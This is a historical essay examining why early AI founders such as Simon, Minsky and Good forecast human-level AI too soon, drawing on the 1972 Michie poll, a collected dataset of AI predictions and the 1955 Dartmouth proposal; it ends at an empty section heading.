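# Why Early AI Researchers Were Overoptimistic

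## The forecasts and the explanations offered for them

Between 1957 and 1970, several founders of artificial intelligence (AI) forecast that machines would match or surpass the human intellect, most of them within about fifteen to thirty-five years. No such machine had appeared by the forecast dates. Historians, critics and the researchers themselves have since offered at least nine explanations, some for why the forecasts failed and others for why able people believed them.

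The field was small and new. Researchers at a handful of American institutions, including the Carnegie Institute of Technology, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the RAND Corporation and IBM, wrote programs that proved theorems, played draughts and chess, or distinguished printed letters. The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), described two routes to an intelligent machine. A designer could imitate the physiology of the brain, as the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was trying to do with his "perceptron", a network of artificial neurons that learns by reinforcement. Or a programmer could analyse an activity that seems to need intelligence and write a program to do it on an ordinary computer, which was the route most researchers took.

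Those programs belong to what is now called symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules. If such a program is given the statements "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining", with a rule for combining them, it will produce "the match is off". It needs no other information about rain. Most interesting problems have too many possibilities to try in turn, so the programs relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search toward likely solutions without guaranteeing one. A chess player has roughly thirty legal moves at each turn, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means examining about 810,000 sequences (30⁴). A program that keeps only the five most promising moves at each turn examines 625, but it sometimes discards the winning sequence.

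A toy domain, or microworld, is a small problem world in which the programmer has specified everything relevant in advance. An example is a table top that holds only coloured blocks, where nothing slips, breaks or belongs to anyone. Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. A program that beats everyone at chess does not qualify, but one that could also draft a company's sick-leave policy, teach a child fractions and diagnose a fault in a lorry would be getting close. Forecasters have defined human-level AI differently, so their wording matters.

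### The forecasts and their dates

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist at Carnegie, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the address, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), with his colleague Allen Newell. Operations research, the mathematics of management decisions, had so far dealt with problems that a manager can put into numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of an executive's important decisions are not like that. Simon's example was writing a sick-leave policy, which requires finding words rather than a quantity. He and Newell held that heuristic programs had begun to handle such decisions.

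Extracts on the economics blog Conversable Economist include the evidence Simon and Newell offered. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Their own program, written with J. C. Shaw, discovered proofs of theorems. One computer designed small electric motors, another played a fair game of draughts, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music in the counterpoint of Palestrina. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few", then made four predictions for the next ten years and one larger claim with no date.

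He made another forecast on his own in 1960, and Marvin Minsky of MIT made forecasts in 1961 and 1967. The wording of all three comes from Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), which traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk. Good returned to the subject after 1959 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). It is disputed whether these few men's views were typical of their field.

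| Year | Forecaster | What he or they forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be world chess champion, will discover and prove an important new theorem, and will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value; most psychological theories will take the form of programs or of statements about programs | 1967 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Machines will handle the same range of problems as the human mind, "in a visible future" | None |
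| 1959 | Good | A "really useful" artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, provided that it comes within 100 years | About 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be technologically capable of any work a man can do, within twenty years | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime" | No fixed year |
| 1962 | Good | A machine with a baby's latent intelligence, which people educate until it can design better machines, and then an explosive development of science | 1978 |
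| 1965 | Good | A machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man is "more probable than not" within the century | 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | Within a generation, few compartments of intellect will lie beyond machines, and the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Roughly 1992 to 1997 |
| 1970 | Good | The same ultraintelligent machine, about 1994, give or take ten years | 1984 to 2004 |

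Every fixed date in the table passed without the prediction being met. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. According to a 1984 column in *Creative Computing* by the chess master David Levy, the strongest programs in 1974, seven years after the deadline, played at just above 1600 on the United States rating scale, where masters start at 2200. Levy had bet in 1968 that no program would win a match against him within ten years, and he won the bet in August 1978. No computer had proved an important new theorem by 1967 either. The predictions about music and psychology are more open to argument, since critics disagree about music and "most theories" is hard to count. Simon meant the psychology prediction literally. In a chapter on his work, Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as saying that programs that simulate thought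 have the same claim to be theories as the differential equations of physics. In 1967 most psychologists did not write their theories as programs.

Some of the other forecasts were worded too cautiously to be refuted outright. In 1965 Good gave better-than-even odds, which a single miss cannot refute. In 1961 Minsky wrote only that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. He was 33 then and died in 2016, before any machine had done so.

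Simon wrote his 1960 sentence in reply to the editors of a volume, who had asked him whether machines would manage the corporation. His reply described the economy he expected in 1985, as Langlois (2002) recounts in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work on rough terrain, in some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving and in services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that he had human-level AI in mind.

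The doubt is only partly justified, because comparative advantage depends on how much better machines are at one job than at another. If a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping in an hour as a person does, and twice as much gardening, an employer who is short of machines will still have the person do the gardening. Simon could therefore consistently believe that machines would be able to do every job and that people would go on doing many of them. His essay does rule out a forecast of general idleness. It is unclear whether he expected any one machine to be able to do every job, since he wrote of machines in the plural.

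Good gave the most detailed reasoning for his forecasts. In the 1962 essay he argued that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were in human form, so the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby would cost many times more than the lizard, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than the baby. He put the price at 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, give or take a factor of ten, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion. He conceded that he might be wrong and that the world might have to settle for machines that were marvellous at retrieving information and uninspired at nearly everything else, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

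### The explanations

Nine candidates recur in the literature.

- Scientists who had seen radar, nuclear weapons and the electronic computer arrive within a few years expected thinking machines to arrive at the same pace.
- Researchers put their faith in a few general methods of problem solving, and assumed that whatever had worked for logic or chess would extend to everything else.
- They trusted introspection, supposing that people can report how they think and that a programmer can turn the report into a program.
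- They mistook success in toy domains for progress in the world outside.
- They underestimated the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger.
- Their programs lacked common sense, the everyday facts and expectations that people rely on without stating them, and nobody knew how to supply it.
- Their computers were far too slow and had far too little memory.
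- Laboratories lived on government money, and bold promises helped to win it.
- People in every trade underestimate how long their own projects will take, and AI researchers did the same.

The nine explanations answer more than one question, so they are not all alternatives to each other. For example, if a human-level machine needs vastly more computing than anyone could buy in 1980, that alone made Simon's date wrong, whatever he believed. But it would not explain why he was confident. He may not have known how much computing the task needed, he may have known and expected computers to become fast enough in time, or he may have thought that clever programs could manage with less. These are different mistakes, and the slowness of the computers does not show which one he made.

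The combinatorial explosion and the lack of common sense were obstacles to the research whether or not anyone had noticed them. The scientific climate, the funding and the ordinary bias of forecasters concern the people making the forecasts, and could also have led them to a confident forecast that happened to come true. General methods, introspection and toy domains can explain both the confidence and the error, because each involved a belief that encouraged researchers but was false, or at least much less true than they supposed.

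### Four tests

A cause can explain a forecast only if it was at work when the forecaster gave the date. A grant that a laboratory won in 1963, for example, cannot have shaped a speech of 1957. The evidence for introspection is unusually direct, because Good gave his reasons in 1959 in the same passage as his date. He wrote that electronic parts might soon run a million times as fast as neurons, that programs had already met with "some limited success", and that people can analyse their conscious thought by introspection, though he added that this does not work very well for unconscious thought. The MIT researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, whom Burck (1964) quotes in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, put the difficulty more strongly, observing that a man who picks out a pattern often does not know how he did it. Introspection can therefore count as a source of confidence, but only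 if the claim is that researchers had met the objection and gave it too little weight.

A belief that optimists and sceptics shared cannot explain why they disagreed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that much smaller components were almost certain within a decade, which is close to what Good expected. Yet in 1963, as Muehlhauser records, Shannon placed machines cleverer than people "a long way in the future". Hopes for hardware were evidently not enough by themselves to make someone an optimist. The two sides did differ over chess. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page includes the recollection of a player who had read the articles on Newell, Simon and Shaw's chess program and laughed at the ten-year prediction because he "knew too much about chess". He was looking at the same program as Simon, but had a better idea of how much it still lacked. His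 recollection is weaker evidence than a prediction written down at the time, however, because he is remembering having been right.

One test of an explanation is whether correcting the mistaken belief it identifies, while leaving the forecaster's other beliefs alone, would have changed the predicted date. Telling Good that the brain is very large would have changed little, since he himself cited the number of neurons in the cortex as the argument against his estimate. By 1965 he had estimated the cost of simulating all of them at a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars a neuron, and he still thought success by 2000 more likely than not. The size of the change also matters. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for chess and it took forty, so a correction that added three years to their forecast would leave most of the error unexplained.

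Several explanations cannot account for Good's forecast in the same paper. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, which would learn meanings by reward and punishment, much as a child does. A fault peculiar to symbolic programs might therefore explain Simon's date, but not Good's.

Between 1962 and 1970 Good's expected date slipped from 1978 to about 1994, lengthening the wait from sixteen years to twenty-four, even though computers had improved a great deal. If his confidence had rested on hardware alone, the wait should have shortened, unless he had counted on even faster improvement. The comparison is rough, because the 1962 date covers a whole sequence of events and the 1970 date a single machine, but it suggests that something other than hardware had come to look harder. Simon's case is more awkward, because he still defended his predictions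 in 1998. When the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to him that year for a reference to the chess prediction, Simon replied that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that in an equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons, adding in brackets that some people never seem to learn (Rapaport and Simon 1998).

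## Whether the whole field was optimistic or only the people quoted since

Four men made nearly all of the early forecasts that later writers repeat. Their colleagues may have shared their views, or these four may just have been the ones who liked to name dates. Most early AI publications don't discuss when human-level AI will arrive, as Muehlhauser points out, and a researcher who thought it was far off had less reason to write about it than one who thought it was near. The best check is to ask many researchers, including those who never volunteered a date, as somebody did in 1972.

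### The poll of 1972

Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh reported the results in *Nature* the following February, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He described the respondents as 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". One question was how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at the adult human level. Michie did not explain how the respondents were sampled, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, as AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, notes on its page *Michie Survey*. Respondents seem to have had only five possible answers, which Muehlhauser sorts into three groups. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

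| Answer in 1972 | Share of respondents | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 at the latest |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

Michie gave the number of respondents as 67, while Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63. Michie refers to "those replying" to another question, so some people probably skipped questions, and 63 may be the number who answered this one. The difference hardly matters. If the 27% who chose twenty years or less were 17 of 63 people, adding four more who agreed with them would raise the share only to 31%.

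The fifty-year answer given in 1972 put human-level AI in 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey published in June of that year, asked machine-learning researchers when machines would collectively be able to perform almost all economically relevant tasks, and they typically put it decades away. So the roughly three in five who had chosen fifty years or less in 1972 were too optimistic. They clearly leaned toward optimism, but only mildly compared with the founders. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, the fifty-year answer will have been ten years too short over a span of sixty, whereas Simon's twenty-year forecast ran out in 1980.

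Grace also points out that the median answer in 1972, fifty years, is longer than the thirty to forty years that respondents gave in almost all later surveys up to 2015. The comparison is rough, because someone who expected to wait thirty-five years may have had to choose between twenty and fifty. Even so, the scientists surveyed in 1972 do not look more optimistic than their successors.

The 1972 poll is a poor guide to what researchers expected in the 1950s and early 1960s. By 1972 they had had sixteen years since the Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, to notice that progress was slow. Some who expected to wait fifty years in 1972 may have expected to wait only twenty in 1960. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists no earlier poll, and the next is from 2005, so nobody can trace any such change. The sample may also have made the field look less optimistic than it was, if people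 "close to" machine intelligence were more sceptical than people in it.

Researchers also had motives for sounding cautious. In June 1972 ten men from machine intelligence research and related industries, Michie among them, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the threats that intelligent machines might pose. They maintained that it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research on society. *artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the meeting, argues that this was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. The dispute was about the effects of intelligent machines rather than when they would arrive, and people need less tact when answering a questionnaire than at a conference, but it is a reason not to take every cautious statement of 1972 at face value.

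Other researchers of the time expressed views similar to those in the poll. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, called machines "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable to human thought. They had run a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the group answered, and may then revise their views. In IEEE Spectrum (1974), they admitted that some of the experts had answered half-heartedly and that AI programs that aimed at great generality typically performed unacceptably badly. Yet they expected prototypes of computer-controlled replacements for hearts, livers and lungs by the mid-1980s, so people who were cautious about human-level AI could evidently still be rash about particular products.

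### The collection of 257 predictions

Much of what people say about the record of AI forecasting comes from a single collection of predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, analysed the 95 that implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when forecasters gave a range and the year they gave a 50% chance when they gave probabilities.

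The forecasts varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. They clustered only at 16 to 25 years ahead, where 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones, or 36% altogether, placed human-level AI. This gives some support to what Armstrong and Sotala call a folk theorem, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. They found much the same pattern among the fifteen forecasts that had already failed by 2012, and suggested that recent forecasters might be making the same mistakes. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a forecast cannot fail until its date arrives, so the failed forecasts were bound to be mostly short ones. Somebody who predicted in 1965 that human-level AI would come in 2040, for example, could not have been among the failures.

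Grace counts only eleven predictions in the collection from before 1980, apart from the 1972 poll, which had more than five times as many respondents. AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and entries that were not about general AI, leaving 65 forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, six of these date from before 1980, and in all six the predicted wait for human-level AI is shorter than the median of thirty years. If each forecast had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is (½)⁶, or about 1.6%.

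So the early published forecasts probably were more optimistic than later ones. However, the calculation treats the six forecasts as independent, and the early forecasters knew each other's views, which makes the six weaker evidence than forecasts from strangers would be. Minsky, for example, added to his 1961 forecast that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed.

The collection also depends on where the searchers looked. Muehlhauser found that only 5 of the 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists. A further 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, mostly for a website that MIRI had created. Searchers from other communities might have found different forecasts.

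AI Impacts tried to estimate how much people who volunteer a forecast differ from people who are asked for one. It compared the public statements in the collection with surveys of similar groups and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. For AI researchers, for example, the median date was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in Kruel's interviews. The estimate is crude, because about half of the comparisons showed no real difference and all the surveys date from after 2000. If the same gap existed in 1960, colleagues who made no public forecast would have said thirty years where Simon said twenty, which would still have been too early.

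### Quotations that weaken in context

Later writers select again when they choose which forecasts to repeat. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) illustrates the optimism of the 1960s with forecasts by Simon, Shannon and Minsky. It quotes Simon's sentence about machines doing any work that a man can do, starting from "Machines". The original sentence begins with "Technologically", and the next, on comparative advantage, begins with "Economically". Readers of the short version cannot tell that Simon was drawing a contrast, though the missing context would only soften his forecast.

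The most extreme quotation of the period is probably not genuine. In a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising, in three to eight years, a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Other researchers reportedly thought this timetable a little wishful and estimated fifteen years. Armstrong and Sotala cite the article as their example of a claim that AI is "just around the corner", as does *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014).

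Minsky denied having said it. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that he wrote a rebuttal, and Muehlhauser, who found their accounts, also found an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, told McCorduck that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also wrote that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. He misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

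The denial is not conclusive. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, and Minsky would have had good reason to disown such a forecast even if he had made it. But Darrach was so careless that it is best to disregard the quotation, along with the fifteen-year forecast he attributed to everyone else.

Minsky may not have been cautious in 1970. In the 1997 interview he said that he had believed in "realism", and cited a remark by John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. The earliest version of the remark that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977, although McCarthy was already giving a range of five to five hundred years in 1972. These ranges are good evidence of McCarthy's views, but Minsky's claim of realism is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 1967, when he was "convinced" that a generation would be enough.

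### Cautious voices in the early 1960s

At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, gave a lecture on the limits of computers, admitting at the start that he was no expert. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it assumed that computers would stay as they were. Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. Minsky then offered several bets, with no dates attached, on what an existing IBM computer could eventually do if programmed properly. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Muehlhauser, who reproduces the exchange, takes it as evidence that the leading optimists did not persuade everyone who heard them. But Pierce was an outsider, so his doubts are weak evidence of what AI researchers thought.

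Claude Shannon is a better witness, since he took part in the Dartmouth workshop. He told the same panel that the mathematician Edward Moore had charted scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled brains, and had put him slightly on the believers' side. Shannon said that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success", and that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer that would be very difficult to invent. In the 1963 article that described machines cleverer than people as a long way off, he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but little that was spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells without a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

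Mitchell presents a quite different Shannon, quoting him as confidently expecting, in 1961, that within ten or fifteen years laboratories would produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". She cites a YouTube film for Shannon's centenary and dates it to 1961. Shannon turned 45 that year, so the film must be much later. It presumably reuses old footage, but the reference does not identify the original occasion.

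If the words and the year are right, Shannon made an optimistic forecast and a cautious one within months of each other. The two do not strictly conflict, because a machine that walked about and obeyed simple orders would look like a robot from science fiction and still fall far short of a human intellect. But Shannon can no longer be counted as the clear sceptic Muehlhauser describes, and Mitchell's quotation does not show that he was optimistic about human-level AI either.

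The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider was cautious in another way, differing from the optimists mainly in how uncertain he was. In a 1960 paper on partnership between people and computers, he reported an Air Force study group's view that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Simon gave the same date, but for a far more demanding milestone. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, then added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

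### How much optimism remains

These corrections don't affect the forecasts of Simon and Newell in 1957, Good from 1959 to 1970 and Minsky in 1967, which all appear in the forecasters' own publications. McCarthy was probably similarly optimistic in the early 1960s. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, although this is a secondhand report. In 1972 about a quarter of the scientists polled still expected human-level AI within twenty years, and most of the others expected it to take much longer. The majority view in 1960 is unknown.

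The optimism about human-level AI had largely faded by the mid-1970s. Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI in the collection published in the two decades after 1970, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all extrapolated from the growth of computing power. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task. Investors who lost money on those had mostly expected too much of a product, a different mistake from Simon's or Minsky's.

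Slow hardware cannot by itself explain the split in the 1972 poll. All the respondents worked with computers of the same period, yet some expected to wait twenty years and others more than fifty.

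## "Giant brains", wartime science and the Dartmouth proposal, 1945–1958

By the time Simon made his predictions in 1957, newspapers had been calling computers "brains" for more than ten years. Scientists had great prestige after the war because they had produced radar and the atomic bomb so quickly. This publicity and prestige may have made AI researchers overconfident, or may only have made other people more willing to believe them.

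### Computers as brains

People compared calculating machines to brains before the electronic computer existed. In 1937 George Gray wrote "A Roomful of Brains" about a calculating machine at MIT funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The comparison spread in February 1946, when the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania announced ENIAC, a room-sized electronic computer for calculating artillery tables. Reporters called it an electronic brain, although it only did arithmetic and its operators had to reset switches and cables by hand for each new problem. Some scientists objected, including the British physicist Douglas Hartree, who wrote to *The Times* that November that the term was misleading because such machines do only what people instruct them to do.

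Edmund Berkeley, who had worked with computers in the insurance business, defended the comparison in *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949). He argued that a machine can think because it can handle information, calculate, reach conclusions and choose. The argument depends on a generous definition of thinking, under which even a thermostat's switching between on and off counts as choosing. Even if the computers of 1949 could think in this sense, that would not show when a computer would be able to do a lawyer's job.

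The comparison also had a technical basis. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described an idealised neuron that fires only if enough of its inputs are firing. A neuron with two inputs works as a logical "and" if it needs both, and as an "or" if it needs only one. Networks of such neurons can carry out logical operations, and so can circuits of vacuum tubes. John von Neumann used the idealised neuron in his 1945 report on the EDVAC, ENIAC's successor, because it let him describe the machine's logic without describing its electronics. He called its store a "memory" and compared its other parts to sensory and motor neurons. But he acknowledged that he was ignoring the more complicated behaviour of real neurons. In *The Computer and the Brain*, published posthumously in 1958, he argued that the nervous system probably uses a logic quite unlike that of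 mathematics.

Researchers therefore did not need newspapers to suggest comparing computers with brains. The American Society for Cybernetics lists von Neumann, McCulloch and Pitts among those at the first Macy conference, a meeting on feedback in biological and social systems held in March 1946, a few weeks after the ENIAC announcement. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), McCarthy traced his interest in AI to a symposium in September 1948 at which speakers compared the computer with the brain. The comparison therefore helped draw at least one future optimist into the field, though it did not immediately make him think of programming a computer to be intelligent. In an earlier memoir, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalled that he had not thought much about using computers until 1955.

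Historians have mostly studied how the imagery affected the public. C. Dianne Martin, in *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), argued from early press coverage that journalists gave readers an exaggerated idea of what computers could do. The phrase in her title comes from a 1963 American survey in which Robert Lee of IBM found two separate attitudes, one that computers were useful tools and the other that they were awesome machines that think. People could hold either or both. The survey is good evidence that the image had spread, but it came six years after Simon's speech and did not concern researchers. Paul Edwards, in *The Closed World* (1996), argued more broadly that American Cold War planners came to see the world as a system that computers could monitor and control. His evidence came from institutional histories, military documents and fiction, which can show that an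 idea was in circulation but not how many AI researchers held it.

Academics also wrote a great deal about the subject. The psychologist George Miller (1966) described in *Thinking machines* an "enormous outpouring" of work on minds and machines over the previous decade or two, and thought it had grown in direct proportion to the machines' complexity.

Perhaps the most extravagant report of the period concerned Rosenblatt's perceptron, which was designed to sort images into two categories. In July 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was paying for the research, expected the perceptron to lead to machines that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their own existence. An article in The Conversation on the booms and busts of AI describes the newspaper story as brief and buried deep in the paper, so it may be better known now than it was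 then. The story appeared eight months after Simon's speech, too late to have influenced it.

### The example of wartime science

Radar, codebreaking and the atomic bomb all suggested that able scientists who concentrated on one hard problem could solve it within a few years. If thinking was a similar problem, it might be solved as quickly. The codebreaking could have impressed only the few people who knew about it, such as I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The British government kept that work secret until the 1970s.

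Some direct evidence suggests that this reasoning influenced the founders. McCarthy recalled that the idea of a summer study came partly from hearing about one the RAND Corporation had held on a defence topic, which people judged a success. He thought that if several people worked on AI full time for a summer, they might make significant progress. His model was a Cold War seminar rather than the Manhattan Project, but the assumption about concentrated effort was similar.

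The atomic bomb was a poor precedent for AI. By 1940 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus and release more neutrons, and they could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need. The American government went on to spend about $2 billion developing the bomb. Nobody in 1955 had a comparable theory of thinking, and McCarthy and his colleagues asked for less than a hundred-thousandth of that sum.

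It is also hard to say which projects forecasters should have compared AI with. A reader commenting on Stuart Armstrong's blog post *AI prediction case study 1* suggested ambitious scientific and industrial projects, naming the Manhattan Project and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s. The first succeeded and the second failed, so even a forecaster who made this comparison would not have found a clear answer.

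### What the proposal promised

In August 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 for a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College. McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" because he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". He and Shannon had been editing a volume of papers. Shannon wanted a modest title for it, so as not to seem arrogant, and McCarthy had found many of the papers pedestrian.

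In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer.

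McCarthy and colleagues promised progress on at least one of the problems, which is less than people often suppose. They did not promise an intelligent machine by the end of the summer or by any other date. Their promise was still bold for ten people and two months, given how little anyone knew about the problems.

The proposal also contains a fairly good list of difficulties. McCarthy and colleagues conceded that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They knew that trying every possible answer to a problem is inefficient. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out any examples.

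Each of them added a statement of his own plans, and these differ a good deal in confidence.

- Minsky warned that a machine that learns by trial and error will progress only by "painfully slow steps" unless it can form abstractions from what it senses. He hoped to have a model of a better machine almost ready for programming by the summer of 1956.
- Rochester wanted a machine to show originality. He thought that copying the brain and writing programs for particular problems would both probably succeed eventually, but that it was unclear "how many years or generations it would take". IBM's simulations of nerve cells had not yet shown how to solve problems that require originality.
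- Shannon proposed to begin with simple machines in simple environments and to work up by easy stages. People who discussed machine intelligence, he remarked, often thought first of the most advanced activities, such as proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. All three activities appear among the four predictions that Simon and Newell made two years later; the fourth was about psychological theories.
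- McCarthy planned to design an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself, as people can in English. He hoped to use it to program a machine that would learn to play games well.

### Whether the proposal was overconfident

Armstrong and colleagues use the proposal as a case study in forecasting, try to judge it by what people knew in 1955, and find it surprisingly reasonable. The proposers were as expert as anyone could be in a field that did not yet exist, and some had learned what computers could and could not do by building working machines. They had divided the problem into parts, and they were used to making a simple model of a complicated problem and improving the model until it was useful. Computers already did mathematics that only highly skilled people had been able to do, and nothing yet suggested that understanding an English sentence would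 be much harder. Armstrong and colleagues admit that they are reconstructing these reasons and that the exercise is somewhat subjective.

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless consider the organisers overconfident, even by the standards of the time. Philosophers had long pointed out how subtle the mind is, and the early successes of formal logic might have come from the easiest problems. Computers also had very little memory. The IBM 701, which Rochester had helped to design, held 73,728 bits in its main memory, about enough for 1,500 words of English. They argue that anyone who expected to build AI was therefore assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted, an assumption that was not obviously right or wrong.

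The argument about memory is not persuasive against McCarthy and colleagues, because they did not commit themselves to running AI on a machine like the 701. They conjectured about what is possible in principle and said that the machines of the time might not be enough. Their claim that programming was the major obstacle is easier to criticize, because they could not know how much computing a good program would need until somebody had written one.

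Armstrong and colleagues also identify a more basic mistake. The organisers understood words such as "concept" and "abstraction" informally, could capture part of that understanding in a formal model, and assumed that they could capture the rest. For example, the organisers described generalisation as adding a new word to a language, together with rules for what sentences containing the word imply. A programmer could easily add "bachelor" in this way, with the rule that every bachelor is an unmarried man, but the rule would not help a computer decide whether to call the Pope a bachelor.

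According to Armstrong and colleagues, the proposal would have seemed ideal if the four men had expressed more uncertainty about which parts might be hard. This is a little unfair to Rochester, who had allowed that the work might take generations. The criticism fits the joint statement better, in which they expected a significant advance without saying what they would count as one.

### What happened in the summer of 1956

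The group never worked together the way McCarthy had planned. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the eight weeks from the detailed notes of Ray Solomonoff, a physicist who attended. Only he, McCarthy and Minsky stayed throughout. Between three and about eight people came to a typical session. Before the meeting, Minsky had bet that the participants would have "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters". On 7 August McCarthy suggested chess as a joint project. Minsky strongly opposed it, Shannon doubted its relevance, and no joint project followed.

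The best results came from Newell and Simon, who stayed only a few days and presented a theorem-proving program they had already been working on. Minsky's idea for a program to prove geometry theorems led to a working one at IBM by 1959. Whether this amounts to a significant advance within a summer is debatable. Solomonoff wrote that he had learned "how poor most thought in this field is", though he added that the others might eventually invent a thinking machine by working on more and more interesting special problems.

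For the fiftieth anniversary, in 2006, McCarthy wrote that he had hoped for a breakthrough toward human-level AI at Dartmouth and that it had not come. He was evidently hoping for more than he and his colleagues had proposed. He complained that the foundation had given only half the money, but said the main reason was that the participants had their own research agendas and would not be deflected from them. *Dartmouth and Beyond*, his slides for an anniversary talk, gives a different main reason, which is that AI presented many more difficulties than anyone had known about in 1956.

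Money was probably the least important of these. In 1987 he had doubted that the group even spent all of the $7,500 it received. The separate agendas explain the lack of joint work, but the unknown difficulties are a much better explanation for why human-level AI was still missing fifty years later. McCarthy and colleagues had named several of the general problems in 1955 without knowing how large they were.

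By 2006 McCarthy also seems to have lost faith in organised effort. According to Chao and Aggarwal's notes in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006), he said in a talk that human-level AI was more likely to come from individual basic research than from programmes recommended by committees. He thought human-level AI was likely, but not assured, by 2056.

### Sceptics with the same experience

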